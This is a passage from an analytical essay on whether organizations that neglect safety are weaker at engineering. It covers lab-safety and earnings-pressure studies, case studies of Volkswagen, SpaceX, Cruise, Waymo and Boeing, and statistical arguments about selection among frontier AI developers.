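After 2008, wet laboratories published 0.28 fewer papers a year than the comparison predicted, a fall of about 3 percent. The 95 percent range runs from 1.24 fewer papers to 0.68 more (standard error 0.49), so the rules could have reduced the laboratories' output by as much as 14 percent or raised it by as much as 8 percent. Galasso and colleagues are right that the data don't support the claim of a large "tax" on research, but the data don't rule out a moderate one.

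Galasso and colleagues found an even smaller effect at UCLA, where the rules changed first. The estimate was a fall of 0.002 papers a year, but the standard error was more than one paper, so the true change could have been a gain or loss of two papers a year in laboratories that averaged fewer than eight. They also found no change in a separate comparison of universities outside the California system, and they describe that estimate as precise. However, they sorted laboratories there by the journals the laboratories published in, which is a cruder method, and the rules at most of those universities probably changed less.

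Eight of the 42 UCLA wet laboratories active throughout the period had used dangerous chemicals especially often before the accident. Compared with the others, these eight went on to publish 1.17 fewer papers a year involving such chemicals, mainly because they used fewer flammable ones. They also became less likely to try dangerous compounds that nobody at UCLA had used before. Their total output did not fall detectably, but they seem to have done less exploratory work with dangerous chemicals. If one of the experiments they avoided would have led to an important discovery, a count of papers would not reflect that loss.

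This study comes close to testing the hope that careless firms fall behind, because it follows the same kind of work before and after an increase in precautions. If carelessness had been holding the wet laboratories back, they should have pulled ahead of the dry ones once they became more careful, but they didn't do so by much, if at all. The result also fits poorly with the race model, in which every added precaution slows a team down. Galasso and colleagues suspect that the time lost to training and paperwork roughly canceled out the benefits of a safer workplace. The university also paid for protective equipment and simplified the paperwork, so the laboratories did not bear the full burden of the new rules.

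In other workplaces, safety has come with a larger loss of productivity. Galasso and colleagues cite research on underground coal mines, where the safety improvements that followed mining disasters were accompanied by an 11 percent fall in productivity. Making a mine safer can take up a large part of the miners' working time, far more than the few seconds it takes to put on a lab coat.

### Straining to meet a forecast

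A public company's share price can fall sharply when its earnings are even slightly below what analysts forecast. eBay's fell 22 percent when its earnings per share for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether the pressure on managers to meet these forecasts leads to more worker injuries.

Caskey and Ozel matched firms' earnings with injury records from their individual factories, warehouses and other sites between 2002 and 2011. The data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly records. They compared firms that exactly met the earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, with all the others. Earlier research had found that firms in the first group were more likely to have done something unusual to reach the forecast. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety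 May Not Mix* (2017), their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that these firms had injury rates about 12 percent higher than the others. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5 to 15 percent. In the raw data, a typical site had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in firms that barely met or beat the forecast, and 3.69 in the rest.

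These firms had more injuries when they cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and when output per employee was higher. The link with output was fairly weak: 10 percent more output per employee went with about 1 percent more injuries. Company accounts don't list safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel could not check directly whether managers had cut it.

The study's comparison group includes any firm that cut corners but still missed its forecast by a cent. The extra injuries therefore occurred at firms that met their forecasts, and some of those firms may have done so by neglecting safety. A firm in a strong position beats its forecast comfortably and doesn't need to strain to meet it. The study fits the idea that firms become careless when they fear falling behind, and it suggests that carelessness can help them keep up for a while.

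Caskey and Ozel point out that injuries can make recruiting harder and lead workers to demand higher pay, but only after a delay. UCLA Anderson Review also describes a 2016 study by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, which found that firms' values fall when their injury rates rise. That finding is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the Oregon study, though an injury could lower a firm's value without bringing it close to closure.

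The same kind of pressure also seems to harm people who live downwind of factories. They have fewer options than workers, who can complain, quit or file a claim. A 2022 study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that American firms released 15 percent more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecasts than when they were far above or below them. These releases are much closer to external carelessness than workplace injuries are.

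### What happens after an inspection

Safe and unsafe firms differ in many ways, so researchers would learn more by making randomly chosen firms safer and seeing how they did. California's workplace safety agency came close to doing this when it randomly chose high-risk workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

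The inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no discernible harm to the firms' survival, sales or credit ratings, and no effect on employment or wages. If safety itself drove firms out of business, as a causal reading of the Oregon study implies, the inspected firms should have done worse.

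However, a comparison of this size could miss a moderate effect on survival. If 5 percent of firms would normally have closed, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3 percentage points between two groups of 409. Inspections could therefore have raised the closure rate from 5 to nearly 8 percent without the researchers being able to tell.

The inspections also changed fairly little. An inspector might tell a firm to replace a missing guard on a saw, which costs little and prevents some expensive injuries. Preventing all disabling injuries might require slower work, more staff and new machines. As with badly run factories, the first improvements may be almost free even if later ones are not. The California study is good evidence that a neglectful firm can usually become somewhat safer without visible damage to its business, but weaker evidence that a very safe firm can compete with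 one that takes few precautions.

Later research supports the finding that inspections prevent injuries. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury, with a plausible range of 3 to 43 percent. They did not examine firms' sales or survival, so their review can't show what the extra safety cost.

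### Who pays for a lapse, and how soon?

These results conflict less once we consider who pays for each safety lapse, and when. The reactors' new owners lost money as soon as a reactor shut down, whereas large Oregon employers left injured workers to bear most of the cost and could easily absorb the rest. In a small firm, everyone notices an injury by the next day, and the survival advantage of firms with injury claims mostly disappears.

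Laboratories are a less obvious case, because a careless professor risks a fire that could destroy months of work. But serious fires are rare, and a precaution that prevents one every few decades saves a typical laboratory almost nothing in a typical year. The prosecution at UCLA meant that professors could face much worse personal consequences after an accident, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. It didn't make careful research any faster, so it is not surprising that they published at about the same rate.

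Caskey and Ozel provide the best evidence for this explanation because they compared firms that were under the same kind of pressure but faced different consequences for injuries. Among firms that only just made their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8 percent lower at sites in states where insuring workers cost more. They were more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong, and they were also lower at firms that depended on government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. These differences are substantial compared with the average excess of about 12 percent. States and industries differ in other ways too, but all three comparisons fit the explanation.

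Who pays does not explain everything. A suitable payer is easy to find once the results are known, and the studies could disagree simply because they measured performance so differently. The explanation would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the result of a new study, such as one checking whether careless firms in Oregon lost their survival advantage after insurance became more expensive.

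An AI company that skips tests for dangerous capabilities is more like the polluting factory than the warehouse with the ladder, because the likely victims are strangers with no union at the company and no insurer to raise its premiums after an accident. A court or regulator could make the company pay, but the Oregon results suggest that the size of the penalty would matter a great deal. A rich company may find it cheaper to pay a fine that would close a small firm than to take the precaution.

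## Can excellent engineers work in a reckless organization?

A single well-documented company can show whether a careless organization has excellent engineers, if outsiders can judge both its neglect and its work. Averages across thousands of firms can't show this about any particular organization. It also helps to know who suffered from the neglect and how the company fared afterwards.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

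For the 2009 to 2015 model years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognize an official emissions test. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while nobody steers, a combination that hardly ever occurs on a road. When the readings matched those of a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on.

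Outside emissions tests, Volkswagen's software weakened the cars' emissions controls. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The harm fell on the people who breathed the exhaust. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can make asthma worse, and an official quoted in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* called the cheating "a threat to public health". The owners' cars ran well, and Volkswagen lost nothing as long as nobody found out. This is an extreme form of external carelessness, because the company had built the precaution and then switched it off.

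Volkswagen's diesels met the emissions standard in the laboratory, so its engineers knew how to clean the exhaust. The company was evidently unwilling to accept the drawbacks of doing so on the road, where running the controls at full strength can use more fuel and wear out parts sooner. This weakens the argument that Volkswagen cheated because its engineers had failed, and that a better team would have built a diesel that was clean, cheap and pleasant to drive all the time.

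The cheating software was also effective. It was in millions of cars for years and fooled the regulators who tested them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros. Yet in 2016, the first full year after it broke, the group sold about 10.3 million vehicles and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Sales are a poor measure of engineering, but a company would struggle to sell that many vehicles without some competence at building them.

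### SpaceX's rockets and its workers

SpaceX is a clearer case, because outsiders can easily check whether a rocket delivered its satellite to orbit. Gizmodo calls the company the world leader in rocket launches. In 2023, SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets 96 times without losing a mission.

SpaceX's record on worker safety is much worse. In an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2023), Reuters concluded that the company had disregarded safety regulations and standard practices at sites across the country. Reuters documented at least 600 injuries since 2014, including 29 cases of broken or dislocated bones, 17 of crushed hands or fingers, and nine head injuries. In June 2014, a worker sat on a trailer load of foam insulation to hold it down because there were no straps, a very well-known precaution. The wind caught the foam, and the worker fell from the trailer and died.

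The total of 600 is less striking than it sounds. A company with 10,000 workers and the industry's average injury rate would have about 80 injuries a year, or more than 600 in eight years. But SpaceX was smaller than that for much of the period, and Reuters' count was incomplete.

Injury rates are better evidence. Carrier Management (2024) cites official data showing that SpaceX's site in Brownsville, Texas, reported 5.9 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, up from 4.8 the year before. The space industry's average was 0.8.

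Some of this gap may come from the type of work. People in Brownsville build and launch very large rockets, while many workers elsewhere in the industry assemble satellites indoors. The increase from 2022 may also partly reflect better reporting, since SpaceX sites had failed to report injuries for years, according to InvestigateWest. But a rate seven times the average is hard to explain by the type of work alone, especially given Reuters' findings about ignored rules.

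A more serious objection is that Brownsville builds Starship, a much larger experimental rocket, rather than the reliable Falcon rockets. Both of Starship's test flights in 2023 ended in explosions. Perhaps SpaceX has a careful team working on Falcon and a careless one working on Starship, which would fit the hope that reckless teams are weaker at engineering.

SpaceX expects to lose rockets in early tests. In October 2024, its Starship team caught a returning booster in the arms of the launch tower, which nobody had done before. It would be odd to call those engineers weak. Comparing injury rates and technical results at each site over several years would be a better test than a company-wide comparison.

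SpaceX can be careful with rockets and careless with people, perhaps because a rocket failure hurts the company more than an injury does. A badly fitted valve can destroy a rocket in front of the customer within minutes. A crushed finger is terrible for the worker, but somebody else can usually finish the job. At Alcoa, protecting workers forced managers to understand the manufacturing process better, but SpaceX evidently learned to make good rockets without protecting its workers nearly as well. It also kept growing despite its injury record, launching more than 130 rockets in 2024.

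### Cruise, Waymo and a product that has to be safe

Injuries to warehouse or factory workers may not affect the quality of the product, but when a driverless taxi hits people, the product itself has failed. This makes driverless taxi companies useful for studying whether carelessness and incompetence are connected.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) includes an analysis of the accident by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent concluded that an ordinary human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive driver would then have stopped to see what had happened. The Cruise car stopped for a moment, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

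The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian and pull over after a side collision. Its software located the impact from the positions of objects the car had tracked just beforehand. At that moment, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

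The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of that lane in the wrong place. It reached 7.7 miles per hour, then stopped after its sensors registered that one wheel had turned a different distance from the others.

Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car behaved as designed, but the design was wrong for this situation. That is an engineering failure, but a strange accident doesn't prove that the engineers were careless. Exponent did not examine Cruise's wider safety practices, and neither did Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated how the company dealt with regulators.

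The evidence of carelessness is stronger for what happened next. By the following morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. The briefers planned to play the full video and answer questions. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the briefers did not point out the dragging. Cruise also kept giving reporters an incomplete account after its leaders knew it was incomplete, because they were preoccupied with showing that the other driver had caused the accident.

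Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false report with intent to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission deserves more weight than the earlier finding by the company's own lawyers.

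The direct penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports a separate $1.5 million penalty from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) mentions a settlement of roughly $10 million with the injured woman. These total about $12 million. According to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, roughly 800 times as much.

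Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars, lost its chief executive and laid off 24 percent of its staff. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the accident. The accident surely made both problems worse, but Cruise might have closed without it.

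It is hard to tell whether Cruise's cars drove worse than those of its main rival, Waymo. In 2023, Cruise calculated that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, IoT World Today reported. Cruise put the human rate in San Francisco at 64.9 crashes per million miles, which implies a rate of about 23 for its own cars.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police over about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than the about 200 that human drivers would have had. In San Francisco, where Cruise did much of its driving, Waymo had only 35 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. Cruise calculated a larger advantage for its own cars, but this doesn't show that they were safer than Waymo's there, because the two companies' figures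 cover different kinds of crash and different groups of human drivers. The institute could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it did not have the company's mileage.

The case for Waymo's engineering is strong. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It publishes its mileage voluntarily, so others can check such claims.

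Waymo has also had lapses. In late 2025, it updated its software because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

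That same month, California banned Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars entered a construction closure and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. State officials said that cars had kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction closure. Its crash figures are limited evidence of freeway safety, because it compares its cars with people driving on other roads.

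Repeated failures after a fix may mean that a problem is difficult, not that the company is careless. Waymo was also more cautious than California required. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it stopped freeway rides in every market, although the state's order applied only to California. But this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems, so the industry's leader was still discovering some of them on public roads.

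The school bus incidents also show that even a taxi company can push risk onto strangers. A crash damages an expensive car and frightens the passenger, so Waymo has a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes. Driving past a stopped school bus usually causes no crash and gets the passenger home a little sooner, but it puts children at risk.

Of these cases, the contrast between Waymo and Cruise still best fits the hope that reckless teams are weaker. Cruise, which treated its regulators badly, is gone, and Waymo, which has the better-documented safety record, leads the industry. But Waymo started in 2009, four years before Cruise, and its owner kept funding it. Its lead may have come from the extra time and money, and may even have given it room to be careful. Cruise was trying to catch up and may have been under more pressure to hurry. Comparing only two companies isn't enough to tell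 these explanations apart.

### Did neglect wear down Boeing's engineering?

Volkswagen and SpaceX suggest that an organization can be careless and capable at the same time. Boeing raises the possibility that this doesn't last.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. A US House committee that investigated the crashes blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

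This was partly an engineering failure, since a single faulty reading should not be able to endanger an airliner. But the same company had designed an economical plane that airlines ordered by the thousand. The neglect first harmed passengers and crew, and then Boeing, when regulators grounded the plane for about 20 months.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. All 177 people on board survived, and eight had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts that secure the plug were missing before the accident.

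The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the missing bolts to Boeing's factory. In September 2023, workers opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but nobody completed the required record. The next day, somebody closed it when none of the specialists responsible for this were at work. Quality inspectors would normally have checked the plug and should have caught the missing bolts, but without a record they had no reason to inspect it.

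The accident is some evidence that Boeing's competence had declined. Refitting a panel with four bolts is easy compared with designing an airliner, and the NTSB described problems with Boeing's process for removing parts as "repetitive and systemic". It also found that the company's program for spotting risks had been inadequate for the previous two years. The problems with removing parts are close to internal carelessness, because Boeing can't build a plane properly without knowing what its workers have removed from it.

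But two failures are too few to show a trend. The MCAS failure was mainly in design, while the door plug failure was in manufacturing and could have happened at a company with excellent designers. Boeing may also have kept worse records in the past without having such a visible accident. Showing that neglect had weakened its abilities would require comparing the company with its own past, for example by counting the defects in each new plane over twenty years. If Airbus had a better record over the same period, it would be less likely that building planes had simply become harder for everyone.

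The door plug accident led to sweeping changes among Boeing's executives and on its factory floors, according to FlightGlobal's *Final NTSB report on Alaska 737 Max 9 blow-out*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that Boeing had improved its training and processes by June 2025, but that NTSB officials still wanted it to get better at identifying manufacturing risks. Some of the damage may therefore be reversible.

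In 2026, Boeing and Airbus still make most of the world's large passenger jets. Yudkowsky and Soares use Boeing's size as evidence that cutting corners can be competitive, but its survival is weak evidence of how good its engineers are, because Boeing could keep most of its customers even if its engineering got considerably worse. An airline that loses faith in Boeing may have to wait years for planes from Airbus and retrain its pilots, and a new manufacturer would need many years to develop a competing jet.

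If neglect weakened Boeing, it did so slowly. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, seven years before the first crash and more than twelve before the door plug blew off. In that time, it designed the plane, won the FAA's approval and delivered hundreds. A careless company that declines that slowly has many years to build something dangerous.

### What famous cases can prove

SpaceX comes close to proving that a careless organization can do excellent engineering, because its rockets fly in public view and its official injury rates are far above average. Volkswagen supports the same conclusion, although its best-documented skill was in cheating on emissions tests. But both companies mainly neglected other people and took good care of whatever their customers would notice, so these cases don't show that a company can neglect its own product and still make an excellent one. The problems at Boeing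 and Cruise suggest that this is harder.

They also suggest that carelessness is often specific to one kind of hazard. A carmaker can design its brakes carefully while lying about its exhaust emissions. Someone who gave each company a single score for care would miss this, and might wrongly expect SpaceX's treatment of its workers to predict the quality of its engines.

Some of the apparent difference between careless and careful firms may also come from how hard investigators looked. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to find out what had gone wrong at Cruise. Few companies without a scandal face such a search, and many of them might have embarrassing messages and ignored procedures as well.

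Famous companies are also a poor guide to how often carelessness and competence go together, because most firms that fail early leave little trace. Suppose 1,000 careless companies and 1,000 careful ones enter an industry, and 10 of the careless ones and 50 of the careful ones become giants. A historian who studied only the 10 careless giants could conclude that carelessness does no harm, even though the careful companies were five times as likely to succeed. Those 10 would still show that a careless company can become a giant.

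## What does the correlation tell us about the few teams that reach the frontier?

The research on factories, software and reactors gives some reason to think that careless organizations are weaker at engineering on average, at least when the neglect hurts their own work. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, and they reached the frontier by being unusual. A tendency across all organizations may be weaker, stronger or reversed in such a group.

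### What a modest correlation leaves open

Suppose care and competence have a correlation of 0.3 across all organizations, and both traits follow a bell curve. The 0.3 is invented, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation across a broad range of organizations.

We can measure both traits in standard deviations from the average. A team that is 2 standard deviations less careful than average is more careless than about 98 percent of teams. With a correlation of 0.3, its expected competence is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, so it is probably weaker than average. But equally careless teams still differ in competence almost as much as teams in general do, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, compared with 1 for all teams.

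If *r* is the correlation and *k* is a team's level of care, the chance that its competence is higher than some level *t* is

P = 1 − Φ((t − r × k) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For the very careless team, *k* is −2, and average competence means a *t* of 0. The formula gives 1 − Φ(0.63), or about 26 percent. One in four of these very careless teams would be more competent than the average team.

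Building a frontier model takes more than above-average competence, and the correlation matters more when the bar is higher. Only about 1 in 900 of these very careless teams would be among the most competent 1 percent of all teams. This supports the hope that careless teams are weaker.

But most careless teams are less careless than that. About one in five of the most competent 1 percent of teams would still be less careful than average. If the correlation were 0.5, about one in fifteen would be.

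### Looking only at the best

Those calculations assume that teams reach the frontier purely because they are competent. Even then, the correlation between care and competence would be weaker among the leading teams than across all teams, because the leading teams' competence is uniformly high. Statisticians call this range restriction.

If selection is on competence alone, the correlation in the selected group is

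r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where *u* is the standard deviation of competence in that group divided by its standard deviation among all teams. For the most competent 1 percent, *u* is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.1. If the leading AI companies showed no obvious link between care and competence, there could still be one across organizations in general. But it would also be a mistake to apply the larger figure to the leading companies.

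*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a test of this effect by Held and Foley, who used the enlistment test scores of 147,288 people in the US Navy. Held and Foley calculated how well aptitude scores predicted performance for everyone, then for progressively smaller groups of high scorers, down to the top tenth. The correlation fell steadily as the group became more selective. Correction formulas gave estimates closer to the correlation for the full group, but they were less accurate when selection was extreme.

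The same problem has affected research on experts. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes how some researchers found no strong association between cognitive ability and skilled performance, and concluded that ability plays no role in becoming an expert. Critics replied that studying only experts leaves out most of the population, and therefore much of the variation in ability.

With only eight companies to score, a measured correlation of 0.3 would also have a 95 percent range from about −0.5 to 0.8.

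### How a correlation can reverse

If carefulness and competence both follow a bell curve, selecting teams by competence alone can weaken the correlation between them but can't reverse it. The correlation can reverse if both traits affect which teams reach the frontier.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated among children in general. But within the school, the academically weaker pupils tend to be the better athletes, because a child who was weak at both would not have been admitted. This effect is known as Berkson's paradox.

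Selection has reversed a correlation in real data. During the Second World War, the US Army let 1,036 soldiers start pilot training regardless of their scores on aptitude tests. Carretta and Ree report that one of the tests had a positive correlation with success in training among all the trainees, but a negative one among those who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. A likely reason is that anyone who met the standards despite a poor score on that test had to be very good at the others.

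Personality research offers a closer parallel to care and competence. Several studies have found that more intelligent people are less conscientious (organized, thorough and persistent). One explanation is that less intelligent people in competitive schools and jobs learn to be methodical to keep up. But *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* also describes research arguing that the true correlation may be zero or positive, and that studies sometimes find a negative one because they looked at a selected group. For example, a university that admits students for their grades will have few who are both lazy and slow to learn. Both explanations could be partly right, since a later study of employees found some support for the first in three of its four samples.

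Selection can raise a correlation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Griffith and colleagues give a rule for two traits that are unrelated in the population. Suppose one trait doubles the chance of getting into the group and the other triples it. If people with both traits are exactly six times as likely to get in as people with neither, the traits stay unrelated inside the group. A higher multiple produces a positive correlation, and a lower one produces a negative correlation.

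Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, hospitals tested people who were very ill, but health workers got tests whether they were ill or not. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* reports that, as a result, being a health worker seemed to protect against severe disease among those tested. Being very ill raised a health worker's chance of getting a test much less than it raised anyone else's.

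Small changes in who enters a sample can also change the result. Griffith and colleagues discuss a study that used reports from a mobile phone app to examine ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug. People taking the drugs were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection based on their symptoms, and more than four times as likely in an earlier, smaller set of the data. Among app users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective.

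It can be hard to tell whether selection has caused a particular reversal. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on more than 34,000 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. In the wider population, people who do well early in a field tend to do better later. Among the very best adults, the correlation was negative, and most had been behind many of their peers when young. Güllich and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people who try several fields first are more likely to find one that suits them.

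Michel Nivard, whose reply appears in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that the reversal is just a mechanical result of studying the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to make a more cautious claim, that selection alone can produce such patterns and that they depend heavily on how narrowly researchers define the elite. The cautious claim is easier to defend, because if adult performance alone decided who counted as elite, and early and adult performance both followed a bell curve, selection would weaken the correlation without reversing it. Selection could explain the reversal only if early performance also affected who ended up in the data, or if there was more than one route to the top.

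For AI companies, too, the effect of selection depends on whether care helps a team reach the frontier or holds it back.

### Two routes to the frontier

Suppose 1,000 teams want to build frontier AI. Half are careful, and 30 percent of those are competent. The other half are careless, and 10 percent of those are competent. That makes 150 careful, competent teams and 50 careless, competent ones. If we score each trait as 1 or 0, care and competence have a correlation of 0.25. One team in ten is richly funded, and funding is unrelated to care or competence.

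In Case A, a team needs at least two of competence, funding and care to reach the frontier. A careful team therefore needs only competence or funding. All 150 careful, competent teams reach it, and so do the 35 of the 350 careful but not competent teams that have funding. A careless team needs both competence and funding, so only 5 of the 50 careless, competent teams reach it.

An observer at the frontier would see 185 careful teams, of which 81 percent are competent, and 5 careless teams, all of them competent. The correlation has reversed, but only to −0.08. Carelessness seems to go with competence here because only a very good team can reach the frontier despite being careless.

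This reversal is too fragile to support strong conclusions, because a few more teams could undo it. If five careless, incompetent teams had also reached the frontier by luck, only half of the careless teams there would be competent, and the correlation would be positive again.

Now suppose investors become more generous and richly fund half of all teams. The number of careless, competent teams at the frontier rises from 5 to 25, although no team has become more careless or more competent.

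In Case B, cutting corners helps a team reach the frontier because it saves time. A team now needs at least two of competence, funding and the speed gained by cutting corners. One team in ten is again richly funded. A careful team needs both competence and funding, so only 15 careful teams reach the frontier. A careless team already has the speed, so it needs only competence or funding. All 50 careless, competent teams reach the frontier, along with 45 careless teams that are rich but not competent.

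| | Careful teams | Careless teams | Correlation | Careless and competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 teams | 500 (30% competent) | 500 (10% competent) | 0.25 | 50 |
| Case A | 185 (81% competent) | 5 (100% competent) | −0.08 | 5 |
| Case A, half of teams rich | 325 (46% competent) | 25 (100% competent) | −0.28 | 25 |
| Case B | 15 (100% competent) | 95 (53% competent) | 0.33 | 50 |

Case B has more competent, careless teams at the frontier than Case A, even though its correlation suggests that careless teams are weaker. In Case B, every careful team at the frontier is competent, compared with only about half of the careless ones, and the correlation is stronger than in the whole population. But 50 of the 65 competent teams at the frontier are careless. In Case A, where carelessness seems to go with competence, only 5 competent teams at the frontier are careless.

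So the number of careless, competent teams matters more than the correlation. If another 100 careful, competent teams reached the frontier in Case B, the correlation would rise from 0.33 to 0.57, but the 50 careless, competent teams would still be there. The new teams might help, for instance by building defences, but the correlation would not measure that.

Counting only the competent teams may understate the problem in Case B. The 45 careless teams that relied on money and speed also built frontier models, and they may be worse at controlling those models.

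Which case is more realistic probably depends on the type of carelessness. Being careful with its own engineering saves a team repair work, so it should help the team reach the frontier, as in Case A. Skipping tests for dangerous capabilities is more like Case B. If so, teams that reach the frontier could be more likely than other teams to be both careful with their own work and careless about risks to outsiders.

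The two cases are simplified. Real teams vary by degree in care, competence and funding, and no fixed rule determines which succeed. Competence might also attract funding, which would bring more competent teams, both careful and careless, to the frontier.

### Winners who took risks

Carelessness could be common among teams that reach the frontier even if it slows the average team. Krakovsky (2004) describes Jerker Denrell's argument that firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while conservative firms end up in the middle. Anyone who studies only the successful firms will therefore see a positive correlation between taking risks and succeeding.

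Suppose careful teams have an average speed of 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and careless teams have an average of 97, with a standard deviation of 15. Careless teams are slower on average, but if reaching the frontier takes 130 points, about 1.4 percent of them will get there, compared with 0.13 percent of careful teams. If there were equal numbers of each overall, careless teams would outnumber careful ones at the frontier by about ten to one.

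*A normative theory of luck* describes a similar model that March published in 1991. In that model, winning under intense competition requires excessive risk-taking rather than merit, so the winners are likely to be firms that took large risks and got lucky. On this view, being at the frontier is some evidence that a company takes risks and weaker evidence that it has the best engineers.

Denrell's argument works only if the gamble can put a company far ahead. A team that habitually skips tests will have some terrible years, but it will rarely be exceptionally fast. Spending most of a company's money on one huge, unproven training run is a better example of such a gamble. A company can take that financial risk and still test its models carefully, so the argument applies to carelessness only if companies that take such risks also tend to be careless.

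### How likely is at least one?

If one capable, careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe, it is more useful to ask how likely it is that at least one exists than to ask about the average company. Suppose there are *n* frontier developers and each has a chance *p* of being both careless and competent. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there are eight developers, each with a 30 percent chance of being careless, and half of careless developers are competent. Each developer then has a 15 percent chance of being both careless and competent. The chance that none of the eight is both is 0.85⁸, or about 27 percent, so the chance that at least one is both is about 73 percent.

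Now suppose that carelessness does weaken engineering, and that only a quarter of careless developers are competent. Each developer's chance of being both careless and competent falls by half, to 7.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of the eight is both falls only to 46 percent. Each developer's chance would have to be no more than about 1.3 percent to bring the overall chance below 10 percent. If the number of developers doubled to 16, a 7.5 percent chance for each would make the overall chance 71 percent, which almost cancels out the improvement.

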